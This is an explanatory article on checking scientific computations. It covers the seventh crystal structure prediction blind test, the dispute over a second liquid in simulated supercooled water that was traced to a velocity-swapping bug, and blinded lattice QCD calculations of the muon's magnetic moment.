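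An entrant might still have recognised a structure from its own program by its exact dimensions. The organisers therefore used a simple energy model of their own to shift every structure slightly, changing no cell dimension or angle by more than 3%. They checked that each structure would still settle into the same packing, and then standardised the atoms' names and order.

This disguise affected some methods more than others. The shifts left many molecules in strained shapes. DFT on the whole crystal always relaxed them back into the right packing, but several methods that treat the molecules separately relaxed them into a different one. Two groups that shared members concluded that the organisers had deformed the structures on purpose, and correcting for this made their results worse. Hunnisett and colleagues report that organisers and participants agreed that the groups' assumption was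 at fault, not the instructions.

The list for XXVII also turned out to lack the exact experimental structure, because the organisers had selected the list with the faulty comparison program. The structure of XXVIII was already public, so only XXXI, XXXII and XXXIII gave a clean test of ranking.

### What the computing time bought

For both XXXI and XXXIII, experiments show that Form B is the more stable of the two target forms at room temperature, so a good method should rank it at or near the top. The table gives Form B's rank for ten of the groups, at room temperature if the group calculated that and otherwise at absolute zero. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour, and the totals cover all the lists a group ranked.

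| Group | Main method | Total core-hours | XXXI, Form B (of 100) | XXXIII, Form B (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | Whole-crystal DFT, corrected | 10,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Toyohashi | Quantum calculations on fragments | 7,300,000 | 4 | 302 |
| XtalPi | Whole-crystal DFT, advanced | 6,200,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Neumann | Whole-crystal DFT, corrected | 1,700,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Machine-learned, one model per compound | 1,400,000 | 10 | 20 |
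| Zagreb | Machine-learned, retrained general model | 510,000 | 12 | 288 |
| Skoltech | Whole-crystal DFT, standard | 220,000 | 10 | 1 |
| University College London | Separate molecules | 210,000 | 43 | Lost |
| Hyderabad | Machine-learned, simple | 50,000 | 12 | 470 |
| Van Eijck | Separate molecules | 1,900 | Lost | 3 |

"Lost" means that the structure no longer matched Form B after the group optimised it. For University College London, the cause was human error. The groups estimated their own hours and used different hardware, so only large differences in hours are meaningful.

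The groups used vastly different amounts of computing. Ten million core-hours would occupy 10,000 cores for six weeks, while van Eijck, who is retired, could have done all his calculations on a four-core desktop computer in about 20 days. But the choice of method mattered more than the amount of computing. The Toyohashi group used over 30 times as much as Skoltech and ranked the stable form of XXXIII 302nd. Among the groups that used whole-crystal DFT, extra computing made no difference on that target. Skoltech used 69,120 core-hours on it and XtalPi 1.8 million, and both ranked Form B first. But whole-crystal DFT did not guarantee success. Hunnisett and colleagues write that all such methods ranked Form B lowest in energy, but their own list of ranks shows that one group, from Prague, placed it 28th.

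More computing time may have helped with compound XXXI. Graz used 400,000 core-hours and ranked Form B first, while Skoltech used 18,432 and ranked it tenth. But Skoltech put both forms within 3 kJ/mol of its lowest-energy structure, so the difference between first and tenth is within the method's error. Graz ranked Form B sixth before correcting for temperature, and the same kind of correction moved Form B from first to third in XtalPi's ranking.

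XXXI also resembles the worked example, because many methods put its two forms only 1–2 kJ/mol apart. Of the 20 groups that ranked it, four lost Form B. Of the other 16, five correctly placed Form B above Form A by the paper's count, or seven by the ranks the paper lists. That is no better than chance, whereas about 11 should have got the order right if each group had a 69% chance of doing so.

### A cheaper substitute for quantum calculations

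For each compound, the Carnegie Mellon group ran DFT on clusters of up to three molecules, trained a neural network on the results and used it to calculate the energies of whole crystals. Hunnisett and colleagues found that this method agreed with experiment in many cases and describe the trained networks as orders of magnitude faster than DFT. At absolute zero, the method put both forms of XXXI within 3 kJ/mol of the lowest-energy structure, as the better DFT methods did. It did worse on the salt XXXIII, putting Form B 5.6 kJ/mol above the lowest-energy structure, possibly because the charge on an ion is distributed differently in a crystal than in isolation.

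Despite this saving, the group's total was over six times Skoltech's for one list fewer, probably because training takes many core-hours however short the lists are, and these were short. If training took 300,000 core-hours, and DFT took 500 for each structure while the trained network took almost none, the network would save time only beyond 600 structures. Several participants complained that the lists gave them no reason to use fast methods. A real search can involve far more candidates, and the team's later paper *Genarris 3.0* (2025) reports that the team did use its networks on its own candidates in the first phase.

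A network trained to reproduce DFT results also reproduces DFT's errors. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) say that general-purpose networks often match the quantum method they were trained on more closely than that method matches experiment. Better networks alone will therefore not establish which of two crystal forms is more stable when their energies differ by 1.5 kJ/mol.

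### Target XXXII: calculations against the known forms

Chemists at the drug company Genentech tried 80 ways of crystallising XXXII and found 25 solid forms. Eight of these contained no water or solvent, and the chemists managed to solve the structures of two, Forms A and B. To compare the stability of the eight, they stirred mixtures of them in a liquid, where a less stable form gradually dissolves and a more stable one grows. Form B was the most stable at every temperature they tried, from room temperature to 100 °C.

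In the calculations, however, no group placed Form A or Form B within 3 kJ/mol of the lowest-energy structure in its list, and the whole-crystal DFT methods all placed both forms more than 4 kJ/mol above it. Only four groups, none of which used whole-crystal DFT, ranked Form B as more stable than Form A.

Hunnisett and colleagues suggest that a more stable form exists but has not yet crystallised because something slows its formation. The experiments cannot rule this out, since stirring compares only forms that somebody has already made. The estimate of 15–45% for late-stage drugs also makes the idea plausible.

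The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the DFT methods use closely related approximations and can share an error. Agreement between codes checks only their precision. A gap of 4 kJ/mol is also not much larger than the usual error of 3 kJ/mol, and with 500 structures in the list, there are many chances for one calculated energy to be too low.

The list also included predictions that resembled the X-ray patterns of the unsolved forms. Most groups calculated a lower energy for those resembling one pattern, labelled N, than for Form B. Hunnisett and colleagues count this as further evidence for an undiscovered stable form. But N is one of the eight forms that the chemists had already made, and it had proved less stable than Form B. If the predictions do represent N, the calculations are wrong about a known form, which makes them less credible as evidence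 for an unknown one.

However, the calculations had already corrected one experimental result for this compound. During the test, the chemists derived a room-temperature structure for Form B from a powder pattern, but it changed into another structure in every group's calculations. Neumann's group proposed a different structure that fitted the pattern better, and nuclear magnetic resonance measurements supported it.

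To settle the matter, a laboratory would have to make the predicted form and stir it with Form B. If Form B turned into the new form, the calculations would be right. The original screen left some ways of making the form untried, such as removing solvent from crystals that contain it. Repeated failure to make the form would prove much less, because the form might only be slow to appear. A more accurate method that does not share DFT's approximations could also help, especially if it first reproduced the measured order of Forms A and B.

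### Organisers who had also competed

CCDC has not always kept organisers and competitors separate. One of its own groups entered the sixth test, and two of the seventh test's organisers, Isaac Sugden and Nicholas Francia, had competed in other groups, Francia with University College London. According to the acknowledgements in Hunnisett and colleagues' paper on generating candidates, the two joined the analysis and writing only after all participants had received the results, so neither could have used his role in the analysis to improve his group's predictions.

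This rule does not cover scoring decisions made after that point. The exact structure of XXVII was missing from the ranking list, so the organisers needed another way to score that target. They decided to compare only the molecule's rigid core, after simulations that Francia worked on showed that its side groups move about. By this measure, University College London was one of four groups that ranked a correct packing first at absolute zero. The organisers had discussed the problem openly with the participants, and several rival groups benefited too. Still, an assessor with no group in the contest, as in CASP, would have been better placed to make the decision.

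### Since the seventh test

CCDC does not appear to have announced an eighth test. As of August 2026, the latest update on its page *The 7th CSP Blind Test* was from October 2024, when the results were published. Behler and colleagues write that new machine-learned models appear almost weekly and that it is hard for benchmarks to keep up.

CCDC's *Overcoming Pharmaceutical and Other Materials Issues Before They Exist* announced a public database of 171,679 entries from past blind tests. Developers can use it to test new ranking methods on other groups' candidate structures without running their own search. But the experimental structures are now public too, so these trials are no longer blind.

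For the next round, Hunnisett and colleagues want entrants to predict the size of the energy difference between two forms and the temperature at which their order of stability reverses. Laboratories can measure both quantities, so a method that got the order right by luck would also have to match the measured values. They also want a test that rewards speed, which would show whether the machine-learned models save as much computing time as their developers expect.

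## Comparing rival codes: supercooled water and solids

When nobody can measure what a program computes, the best available check may be a second program. From 2011 to 2018, two groups of theorists disagreed about such a calculation. David Chandler and his graduate student David Limmer, at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated a model of very cold water and found one liquid phase. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton University simulated the same model and found two. A model has only one correct answer under given conditions, so at least one group had made a mistake. Nobody located it until one group could read the other's code.

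### The idea of a second liquid

Water without dust or other impurities can be supercooled, meaning that it stays liquid far below 0 °C, but at about −40 °C it freezes almost at once, however pure it is. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018), the fullest account of the dispute, begins with a 1976 experiment in which Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that water's compressibility climbs steeply below −20 °C, as if the liquid were approaching an abrupt change that freezing hides.

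In the early 1990s, Gene Stanley of Boston University suggested that the hidden change is a split into two liquids of different density. The two would become indistinguishable above a critical temperature, as liquid water and steam do above 374 °C at high enough pressure. The idea could also explain some unusual properties of ordinary water, such as its maximum density at 4 °C.

Since experiments could not reach the relevant temperatures, theorists turned to simulation. The two groups used ST2, a model that treats each water molecule as a rigid body carrying a few electric charges.

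### Basins and random moves

The density of a few hundred simulated molecules fluctuates. The free energy of a density ρ is F(ρ) = −kT ln P(ρ), where P is the probability of that density, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Densities that occur often have a low free energy and form a basin in a graph of F against ρ. Two equally deep basins mean that two phases can coexist, while a single basin means there is only one phase. In a later Princeton calculation with 192 molecules, the two liquid basins lay at about 0.90 and 1.15 grams per cubic centimetre, with a barrier of about 4kT between them. The density at the top of the barrier would therefore occur about e⁴, or 55, times less often than the density at the bottom of a basin.

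Ice in this model also has a density of about 0.90, so density alone cannot distinguish it from the lighter liquid. Both groups therefore came to map the free energy against both density and a second quantity, Q₆, which measures how regularly the molecules are arranged. Q₆ is about 0.05 in the liquids and 0.5 in ice.

A Monte Carlo program estimates the probabilities by trying random moves. For each move, it proposes a new arrangement of the molecules and calculates the change in energy, ΔU. It accepts every move that lowers the energy and accepts one that raises it with probability e^(−ΔU/kT). After enough moves, it has visited each arrangement as often as the model's molecules would at temperature T.

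Supercooled molecules rearrange so slowly that a simulation using small random moves takes a very long time. The Berkeley group therefore used hybrid Monte Carlo, in which each proposal is a short simulation of the molecules' motion, starting from random velocities. The program then accepts or rejects the result according to the change in total kinetic and potential energy. This rule gives the right probabilities only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the natural spread of velocities at temperature T.

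Limmer and Chandler (2011), in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*, mapped 216 ST2 molecules at 235 K (−38 °C) and about 2,200 times atmospheric pressure, and found one basin for a liquid and one for ice. The 2009 Princeton calculation had tracked density but not Q₆, so they concluded that its second liquid was water that was freezing.

### Checks that missed the fault

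Chandler presented this result at a conference in the spring of 2011, with Debenedetti in the audience. The groups agreed to exchange static configurations, which are snapshots of the molecules' positions. If both programs calculate the same energy for the same snapshot, they are using the same forces. This was a sensible first check, and it would have caught a mistyped constant. It could not catch the actual fault, which was in how the Berkeley program chose velocities, because the snapshots contained only positions.

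Limmer and Yang Liu, the student who had run the Princeton simulations, corresponded for months without finding the cause. In 2012 the Princeton group published new results before the two sides had agreed on an explanation. Both sides told Physics Today that relations soured then, and Limmer said they communicated only through journals afterwards.

The Berkeley group mainly objected that the Princeton runs were too short for the ice to finish forming. In a conference abstract, Chandler and Limmer wrote that they had reproduced the rival results and established that these were "artifacts of finite time sampling". Debenedetti hired Jeremy Palmer, who helped make the Princeton code three or four times faster, but the longer runs still produced no ice in the second liquid. This answered the objection but did not reveal the fault, which was in the Berkeley program. Longer runs of that program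 would not have revealed it either, because they would only have estimated the wrong probabilities more precisely.

Other groups also checked the result. Sciortino, Saika-Voivod and Poole (2011), in *Study of the ST2 model of water*, found two liquids and no sign of crystals. Palmer, Poole and colleagues, in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, review three more free-energy studies that soon followed and also found two liquids. But none of the three mapped the region where ice lies, so Chandler could still argue that their second liquid was turning into ice. One outside group, led by Niall English, reported that the two liquids could not coexist. The reviewers object that its simulations started with the liquids at very different pressures, which would make them mix in any case. All four reviewers had published evidence for two liquids, so they were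 not neutral.

In a second paper under the same title, Limmer and Chandler (2013) reported a single liquid in three variants of ST2. According to the review by Palmer and colleagues, the Berkeley group had simulated only one variant and calculated the maps for the other two from it, so the three results were not independent, and any error in the first would have carried over to the others.

In 2014 the Princeton group published its most thorough test, in *Nature*. The group computed the liquid part of the map with six sampling methods, and all six gave two basins. It also sampled the path from the light liquid to ice and back. If the second liquid had been half-formed ice, the two directions should have given different free energies, but they agreed. The Berkeley group had also used one of the six methods, hybrid Monte Carlo. The disagreement therefore had to come from how one of the groups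 had implemented the method, but the Princeton results could not show what the Berkeley program did differently.

Chandler (2014) rejected the new evidence in *Illusions of phase coexistence*, partly by questioning how the barrier between the basins grew with system size. If two liquids coexist, the barrier should grow with the area of the boundary between them, and so in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of molecules. The Princeton group had found growth consistent with this in systems of 192 to 600 molecules, but Chandler showed that a straight line also fitted the data. Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) replied that no such calculation could single out one exponent, and that several exponents fitted Chandler's own data on freezing equally well. Both sides were right about the fits, so the barrier data could not settle the dispute.

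Their reply also contained a better clue. The Princeton group calculated that the Berkeley maps implied a melting point for ice about 40 degrees too low in two variants of the model. A simulation running hotter than its nominal temperature would produce this error, because its ice would melt while the nominal temperature was still low. Chandler had already written, in the criticism they were answering, that his data were insufficient to locate the melting point, and the clue led no further at the time.

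In 2015 Frank Smallenburg and Francesco Sciortino avoided the problem of slow freezing. They made the bonds between ST2 molecules gradually more flexible, which makes ice less stable. With enough flexibility, both liquids were more stable than ice, so neither could be turning into it. The split between the two liquids could be followed continuously from the original model to the flexible one. This is the strongest evidence that the second liquid in ST2 is not ice, because it does not depend on a judgment of how long a simulation should run. But it did not explain the Berkeley result.

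### Getting the other side's code

Palmer publicly suggested at a 2013 meeting in Bristol that the Berkeley code contained a bug. He and Debenedetti asked for the code late that year. Palmer does not recall an outright refusal, but no code arrived. In their 2014 reply to Chandler, Palmer and colleagues announced that they would publish their own code, partly in the hope that Berkeley would do the same. This gave outsiders a chance to find mistakes in the Princeton code, but the fault was in the Berkeley code.

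Limmer later told Physics Today that he had been willing to share the code but had no time or staff to make it usable for outsiders. He pointed out that Debenedetti could bring people in to clean up, document and test the Princeton code. The complaint is reasonable, because research code is often hard for anyone but its author to run, but even an untidy copy would have let the Princeton group read the steps that the Berkeley papers left out.

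Those papers did not give enough detail to rebuild the program. The 2011 paper by Limmer and Chandler states how often the program proposed each kind of move and what share it accepted, but its methods section does not explain how the program chose starting velocities. A reader who rebuilt the program from this description would naturally have used the standard procedure, and so would have removed the fault without knowing it existed.

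In early 2016 Chandler published another criticism in *Nature*. He argued that the Berkeley calculations were reliable because they used LAMMPS, a standard and well-documented simulation package, and added that the scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group asked for them almost immediately, but received a working version only after several emails and an appeal to the journal's editors.

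Palmer, by then at the University of Houston, took only about a week to read the code's basic structure and pick out three or four places where a mistake might be. He and his colleagues tested these one by one and found the error within a few months. They found it because they could read the program and change one part at a time. Rerunning the code unchanged would only have reproduced the single liquid.

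### The swapped velocities

At the start of each short simulation, the Berkeley program picked two molecules at random and exchanged the velocities of their atoms. This creates no new velocities, but it can give a molecule velocities that are incompatible with its shape. An ST2 molecule is rigid, so its atoms can move only in ways that keep the distances between them fixed. Velocities that meet this condition in one molecule generally do not meet it in another with a different orientation.

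Palmer and colleagues report in their review that when they set the program to 300 K, the molecules started their runs moving from place to place as if at about 597 K but rotating as if at about 3 K. A rigid molecule can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and at equilibrium each of these six motions should have the same average energy. The two temperatures average 300 K, so anyone who checked only the total kinetic energy would have seen the correct value.

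The error then affected how the molecules were arranged, because the acceptance rule assumed correct velocities. According to Physics Today, the molecules behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than their assigned temperature. One estimate puts the critical temperature of a close variant of ST2 at 246 K. In a simulation set to 235 K, an excess of just over 11 degrees would therefore be enough to merge the two liquids into one.

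The fault may also explain why Limmer and Chandler were so sure that their rivals had mistaken freezing water for a liquid. Their explanation assumed that density settles much faster than the orderly arrangement of molecules, and it would appear to do so if the simulated molecules moved too fast and rotated too slowly. The Princeton group found no such difference in the light liquid, and found that density settled more slowly than the arrangement in the dense liquid.

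*The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), an abstract for a talk on the findings, describes the errors as easy to detect with three consistency checks from statistical mechanics. The Berkeley program's energies did not follow the Boltzmann distribution, and its translational and rotational temperatures did not match. Its average energies at atmospheric pressure also differed from those of two independent codes, one of which belonged to Yicun Ni and James Skinner, who were in neither group. The groups could have compared average energies in 2011, because the comparison requires neither a map of basins nor agreement about freezing.

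In the most convincing test, the Princeton group changed only the velocities in the Berkeley code. The original code reproduced the published map, which showed one liquid. When the group replaced the velocity swap with the standard random draw, the same code produced a map with two liquids and passed the consistency checks. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2018) published the analysis in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* as a comment on the two Berkeley papers. They were rivals with a stake in the outcome, but this kind of finding requires little trust because anyone with the code can make the same change.

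Chandler died in April 2017, two months after the Princeton group submitted its comment. Limmer continued to defend the work, telling Physics Today that a program need not choose velocities in any specific way to sample correctly, and that many valid schemes use fictitious motion to speed up a calculation. The journal invited him to respond to the comment, but his response did not pass peer review.

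A program may draw its velocities from another distribution, as Limmer argues and the review by Palmer and colleagues accepts, but it then needs a different acceptance rule. The Berkeley program kept the standard one. A valid scheme would also have given the same average energies as the independent codes.

The Berkeley group had tested its method on another model, mW, and found only one liquid, a result other researchers agree with. In mW each molecule is a single point with no orientation, so swapping velocities between two molecules does not disturb the velocity distribution. If the program used the same swap for mW, the test could not have exposed the fault, and its success would have given false reassurance about ST2.

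### How computing speed affected the dispute

The group with the faster program could accuse the other of stopping its simulations too soon. The objection turned out to be wrong, but the slower group, at Princeton, had to improve its software before it could do the runs needed to answer it. Near the supposed critical point, ST2 molecules take about 40 nanoseconds to rearrange their bonds, so a one-microsecond simulation of ordinary molecular motion, which was near the limit of what computers could do, covers only about 25 such periods.

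The error in the Berkeley group's program was in the same part that made it fast. Hybrid Monte Carlo is a legitimate way to save time, but some of the apparent advantage may have been false, since molecules that behave as if they are hotter also rearrange faster. A speed-up needs testing first under easy conditions, where slower programs can supply the answer. *Hybrid Monte Carlo with LAMMPS* (Guo, Haji-Akbari and Palmer, 2018) later presented a documented version of the method with its consistency checks. In July 2025, LAMMPS added hybrid Monte Carlo as a built-in feature through the *fix hmc* command, which has an option for rigid molecules.

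Palmer told Physics Today that the dispute might not have lasted seven years if the Berkeley group had disclosed its procedure. He and his fellow reviewers want public access to code and data to be required, especially when a scientific dispute depends on the code. The case supports them, since someone who read the code took months to find a fault that both sides had missed in five years of argument. Journals could enforce such a rule before publication, when authors still have a reason to tidy their code.

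### An organised comparison of codes for solids

Many groups in the blind test ranked crystal structures using density functional theory. Developers of codes for this theory have found a less hostile way to check one another's work. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere et al., 2016) compared many codes on crystals of the chemical elements. All the codes used the same approximation for how electrons interact, so any differences in their results had to come from the numerical methods, the settings or mistakes.

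Each code calculates the energy per atom of a crystal at several volumes, from 6% below the equilibrium volume to 6% above it. The energies form a curve with its minimum at the equilibrium volume. To compare codes a and b, the developers line up the lowest points of the two curves in energy and calculate

Δ = √[ (1/(V₂ − V₁)) ∫ (E_a(V) − E_b(V))² dV ]

with the integral running from the smallest volume, V₁, to the largest, V₂. Delta is therefore a typical vertical distance between the curves, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. If it is zero, the codes agree on both the crystal's equilibrium volume and its resistance to compression.

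For example, suppose two codes agree on a metal's stiffness but differ by 1% on its volume. If each atom occupies 15 cubic ångströms and the metal's bulk modulus, which measures its resistance to compression, is 100 gigapascals, Delta is about 3.2 meV per atom. For a crystal one hundredth as stiff, the same 1% disagreement gives a Delta of 0.03 meV per atom. A small Delta can therefore mean that the codes agree well or that the crystal is soft.

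Lejaeghere and colleagues found that recent codes differed from one another by about as much as high-precision experiments do, while older methods agreed less well. In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations via reproducible and universal workflows* (2024), Bosoni and colleagues extended the comparison from elements to oxides. They built their reference results with two independent codes that treat all of an atom's electrons explicitly, and added measures of disagreement that depend less on a crystal's stiffness. They also automated the calculations so that others could repeat them.

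A comparison of this kind shows developers where their own code departs from the rest, so they can inspect it without first obtaining a rival's code. The Berkeley and Princeton groups had no agreed set of simple test quantities, so they argued about the hardest quantity that either could compute. But developers who see the other results can also adjust settings until their own code agrees with them. Some groups behind rival lattice calculations of the muon's magnetism avoid this danger by blinding their analyses.

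Delta measures only precision, because all the codes solve the same approximate equations. If the approximation gives a crystal the wrong volume, perfect codes will all give that volume and Delta will be zero. The crystal calculations for compound XXXII may share an error of this kind.

### What is known about real water

The corrected Berkeley code likewise showed only that ST2 has two liquids. Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether the end of the dispute had brought the answer for real water any closer, and he said no. ST2 reproduces some of water's properties but gets many others wrong.

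Other models give different locations for the critical point. The review by Palmer and colleagues gives estimates of 180 K for one model, 207 K for another and 246 K for a variant of ST2, at pressures from about 500 to 2,100 times atmospheric. The mW model has no such point. These differences come from the forces each model assumes, so checking each program more carefully would not remove them.

In *Two-State Thermodynamics and the Possibility of a Liquid-Liquid Phase Transition* (2016), Singh and Biddle studied TIP4P/2005, one of the most accurate water models with simple forces. Their results suggest a critical point, at least for the sizes and durations they could simulate. *Free energy calculations and unbiased dynamics reveal a continuous liquid-liquid transition* (2021) reports a gradual rather than sudden change.

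Thomas Gartner and colleagues at Princeton, in *Liquid-liquid transition in water from first principles* (2022), based their model on calculations of the electrons instead of adjusting its forces to fit measurements. They used machine learning to make the simulation feasible. Wilkinson (2022), in *The Two Faces of Supercooled Water*, called their result the strongest computational support so far for the existence of two liquids. It is better evidence about real water than ST2 can provide, but it depends on the accuracy of the electronic calculations. Palmer and colleagues had noted in their review that such calculations still predicted water's thermodynamic properties less well than the best adjusted models.

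Researchers have also moved closer to the disputed region in experiments, keeping droplets about ten micrometres across liquid for milliseconds at 229 K. In 2017 a group including Anders Nilsson reported that as water cools, its compressibility rises to a maximum and then falls, as the theory of two liquids would predict above the critical temperature. Frédéric Caupin and colleagues disputed the analysis. Kim and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Comment on "Maxima in the thermodynamic response and correlation functions"* that the objections did not affect their conclusion. The maximum alone cannot settle the question, because it also fits some explanations without a second critical point.

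In 2020 Nilsson's group published *Experimental observation of the liquid-liquid transition in bulk supercooled water under pressure* in *Science*. Their experiment is more direct evidence for the transition than any simulation. But in December 2022 Wilkinson still described the transition as difficult to detect, because the water freezes before experimenters can finish the necessary measurements.

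## The magnetism of the muon: rival calculations done blind

The muon is a short-lived relative of the electron, about 207 times heavier, and it acts as a tiny magnet. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicts the strength of that magnet. For about twenty years the prediction disagreed with experiment, a possible sign of undiscovered particles. The disagreement has largely disappeared since 2020 because theorists now compute the hardest part of the prediction on supercomputers.

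Few groups have the computing resources for the whole calculation, so others have checked it by calculating a part that needs less. In the seven-year dispute over supercooled water, each side defended a result it had already published. The muon groups try to avoid this by hiding their results from themselves until they have settled their methods.

### The quantity and its hardest term

A number called g describes the strength of the muon's magnetism. In simple quantum mechanics, g is exactly 2. Davies (2025) explains in *Muon g-2* that particles which briefly appear and vanish in the surrounding vacuum raise g by about 0.1%. Physicists quote the excess as the anomalous magnetic moment, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.001166.

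All kinds of particles can contribute to this excess, including any not yet discovered. In most theories of new particles, the effect grows with the square of the mass of the particle under study. The muon is therefore about 43,000 times more sensitive than the electron, as *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) reports. To measure a, experimenters send muons around a magnetic ring. The muons' spins turn slightly faster than the muons circle the ring, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to a.

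The values below are in units of 10⁻¹⁰. In the 2020 prediction, electromagnetism contributes 11,658,471.9 to a, with an error of about 0.01, and the weak force contributes 15.4. The strong force, which binds quarks together, contributes 693.7 ± 4.3. That is 0.006% of the total, but it accounts for almost all the uncertainty.

Most of the strong-force contribution comes from hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and back again. (Hadrons are particles made of quarks.) Davies calculates that theorists need to know this term to within about 0.5% to come close to the precision of the experiment. They have two ways to get it.

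The older method uses collision data. When an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate, they produce a photon that can turn into hadrons. The rate of this process at each energy determines the size of the vacuum polarisation. Theorists combine the measured rates from many experiments and sum them over energy, giving more weight to low energies. About 75% of the result comes from collisions below 0.9 gigaelectronvolts, which mainly produce pairs of pions, the lightest hadrons.

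The other method, lattice QCD, starts from the equations of the strong force (quantum chromodynamics, or QCD). A program divides a small box of space and time into a grid and generates thousands of random samples of the quark and force fields on it. It then measures how strongly the electric current at one moment is correlated with the current a time t later. If C(t) is this correlation, the leading part of the vacuum polarisation is

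a = α² ∫₀^∞ K(t) C(t) dt

where α is the strength of electromagnetism and K(t) is a known function that depends on the muon's mass. Physicists give t in femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres), the distance that light covers in that time.

### A consensus and a calculation that contradicted it

The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international collaboration of physicists, published a recommended prediction of 11,659,181.0 ± 4.3 in its 2020 White Paper, using collision data for the vacuum polarisation. The measurements available in 2023 averaged 11,659,205.9 ± 2.2. The difference of 24.9 ± 4.8 is about five standard deviations, which particle physicists would normally accept as a discovery.

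In 2021 an experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, published its first result, which confirmed an older measurement from Brookhaven National Laboratory. On the same day, according to *Hadronic Vacuum Polarization and the MUonE proposal* (2022), *Nature* published a lattice calculation by the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration. BMW's value for the leading vacuum polarisation was 707.5 ± 5.5. *Theoretical summary of Moriond 2022* (2022) puts this about 14, or 2%, above the values from collision data. Adding 14 to the 2020 prediction reduces the gap from 25 to 11, which is less than two standard deviations.

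BMW's result agreed much better with the muon experiment but disagreed with two decades of collision data. Other lattice results could not show which was right, because most had errors of about 2%, or 14 units, as large as the difference in dispute.

A calculation as precise as BMW's was hard to repeat. The random noise in C(t) grows rapidly with t, so the part of the integral at large t needs very large numbers of samples. It also needs a large box, because pions travel far enough to be affected by the walls. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that BMW enlarged its box from 6 to 11 femtometres for some runs. At the same grid spacing, that took nearly six times as many grid points. The finest grid in the group's later work has about 400 million points, and the group used about 5,000 samples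 of it. The acknowledgements list time on 13 supercomputers at computing centres in five countries. Rival full calculations with errors below 1% did not appear until late 2024.

### Checking a third of the answer

Meanwhile, other groups checked the part of the integral that is easiest to compute precisely. The RBC/UKQCD collaboration had proposed in 2018 to multiply the integrand by a "window", a smooth function that is close to 1 between two chosen times and close to 0 elsewhere. The usual choice runs from 0.4 to 1.0 femtometres:

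W(t) = ½ [tanh((t − 0.4)/0.15) − tanh((t − 1.0)/0.15)]

W is 0.96 in the middle of the window, 0.5 at each edge and almost zero at 2 femtometres. It removes the earliest times, where the coarse grid distorts the result, and the late times, which need the most samples and the largest boxes. The remaining piece is about 236 units, a third of the total.

Theorists can apply the same window to collision data. A standard formula converts the measured rates at each energy into C(t), which they then multiply by W(t) as they do on the lattice. Each lattice group could therefore compare its result with BMW's and with the value from collision data.

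Several groups did so, including RBC/UKQCD, the Mainz group, the Extended Twisted Mass collaboration, χQCD and the Fermilab/HPQCD/MILC collaborations. Most compared the light-quark part, which comes from up and down quarks and makes up about 90% of the vacuum polarisation. Their results agreed with one another, with errors of 1% or less. The latest BMW value for this part is 3.7% higher than the value from collision data taken before 2023, a difference of six standard deviations.

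The window results made it very unlikely that a mistake specific to BMW had caused the disagreement with the data, and they showed that the disagreement did not depend on the noisy late times. A 3.7% difference in the window is roughly 8 units, about half of the 14 by which BMW's total exceeded the collision data. But the check did not cover the other two thirds of the integral, so BMW could have been right in the window and wrong elsewhere.

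A part of the calculation that takes little computing is a useful check only if the rivals disagree about it. This window is especially sensitive to energies near the rho resonance, a peak in the production of pion pairs, where the collision experiments disagree most with one another. In the tail beyond 2.8 femtometres, all the experiments agree with one another and with the lattice calculations, so a comparison there would have shown almost nothing about the dispute.

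### The full calculations

In July 2024 BMW and a second group, DMZ, posted a new calculation of the whole term. It appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024). According to a press release from the Jülich research centre, *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026), most of the computing took place on Jülich's own machines, which include JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer.

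The calculation is a hybrid because it takes the tail beyond 2.8 femtometres from collision data. The tail supplies only about 5% of the value, but computing it on the lattice would have added a good deal to the error. Three members of the project, Davier, Malaescu and Zhang, have long specialised in the collision-data method, and Davier and colleagues had supplied one of the two analyses behind the 2020 consensus. People with experience of both methods therefore agreed on where to join the two.

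Particle.news' *New Calculation Resolves Muon g‑2 Discrepancy* gives the published value as 715.1 ± 3.4. This is 7.6 higher than BMW's earlier result, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations according to Stokes and colleagues. The Standard Model prediction based on the new value is within half a standard deviation of the experimental result.

Later in 2024, RBC/UKQCD and the Mainz group confirmed the result with their own calculations, which had larger uncertainties. In *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2024), Fermilab/HPQCD/MILC extended their work from the window to the full light-quark part.

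### Hiding the answer from the analysts

By 2024 everyone in the field knew that a result near 693 would agree with the collision data, one near 707 with BMW's earlier result, and one near 718 with the muon experiment. Lattice analysts make many decisions that can move the answer by a few units, so a preference for one of these values could influence the result. Davies describes blinding as standard practice among lattice analysts.

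In the melting-point example, a colleague hid the result by adding a secret number. Lattice groups instead multiply their data by a secret factor. Suppose the true result of a group's simulations is 700 and the factor is 1.03, so the analysts get 721. If they know only that the factor is between 0.95 and 1.05, the true result could be anything from 687 to 759, so they cannot tell which camp it falls in. At the end they divide by the factor to recover the true result.

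The analysts can still do most of their work with the factor applied. An error of 7 on a result of 700 becomes 7.21 on 721, which is still 1%. Two fits that differ by 2% still differ by 2% after the multiplication, so the analysts can compare fits and find inconsistencies without learning which fit is closer to the experimental value.

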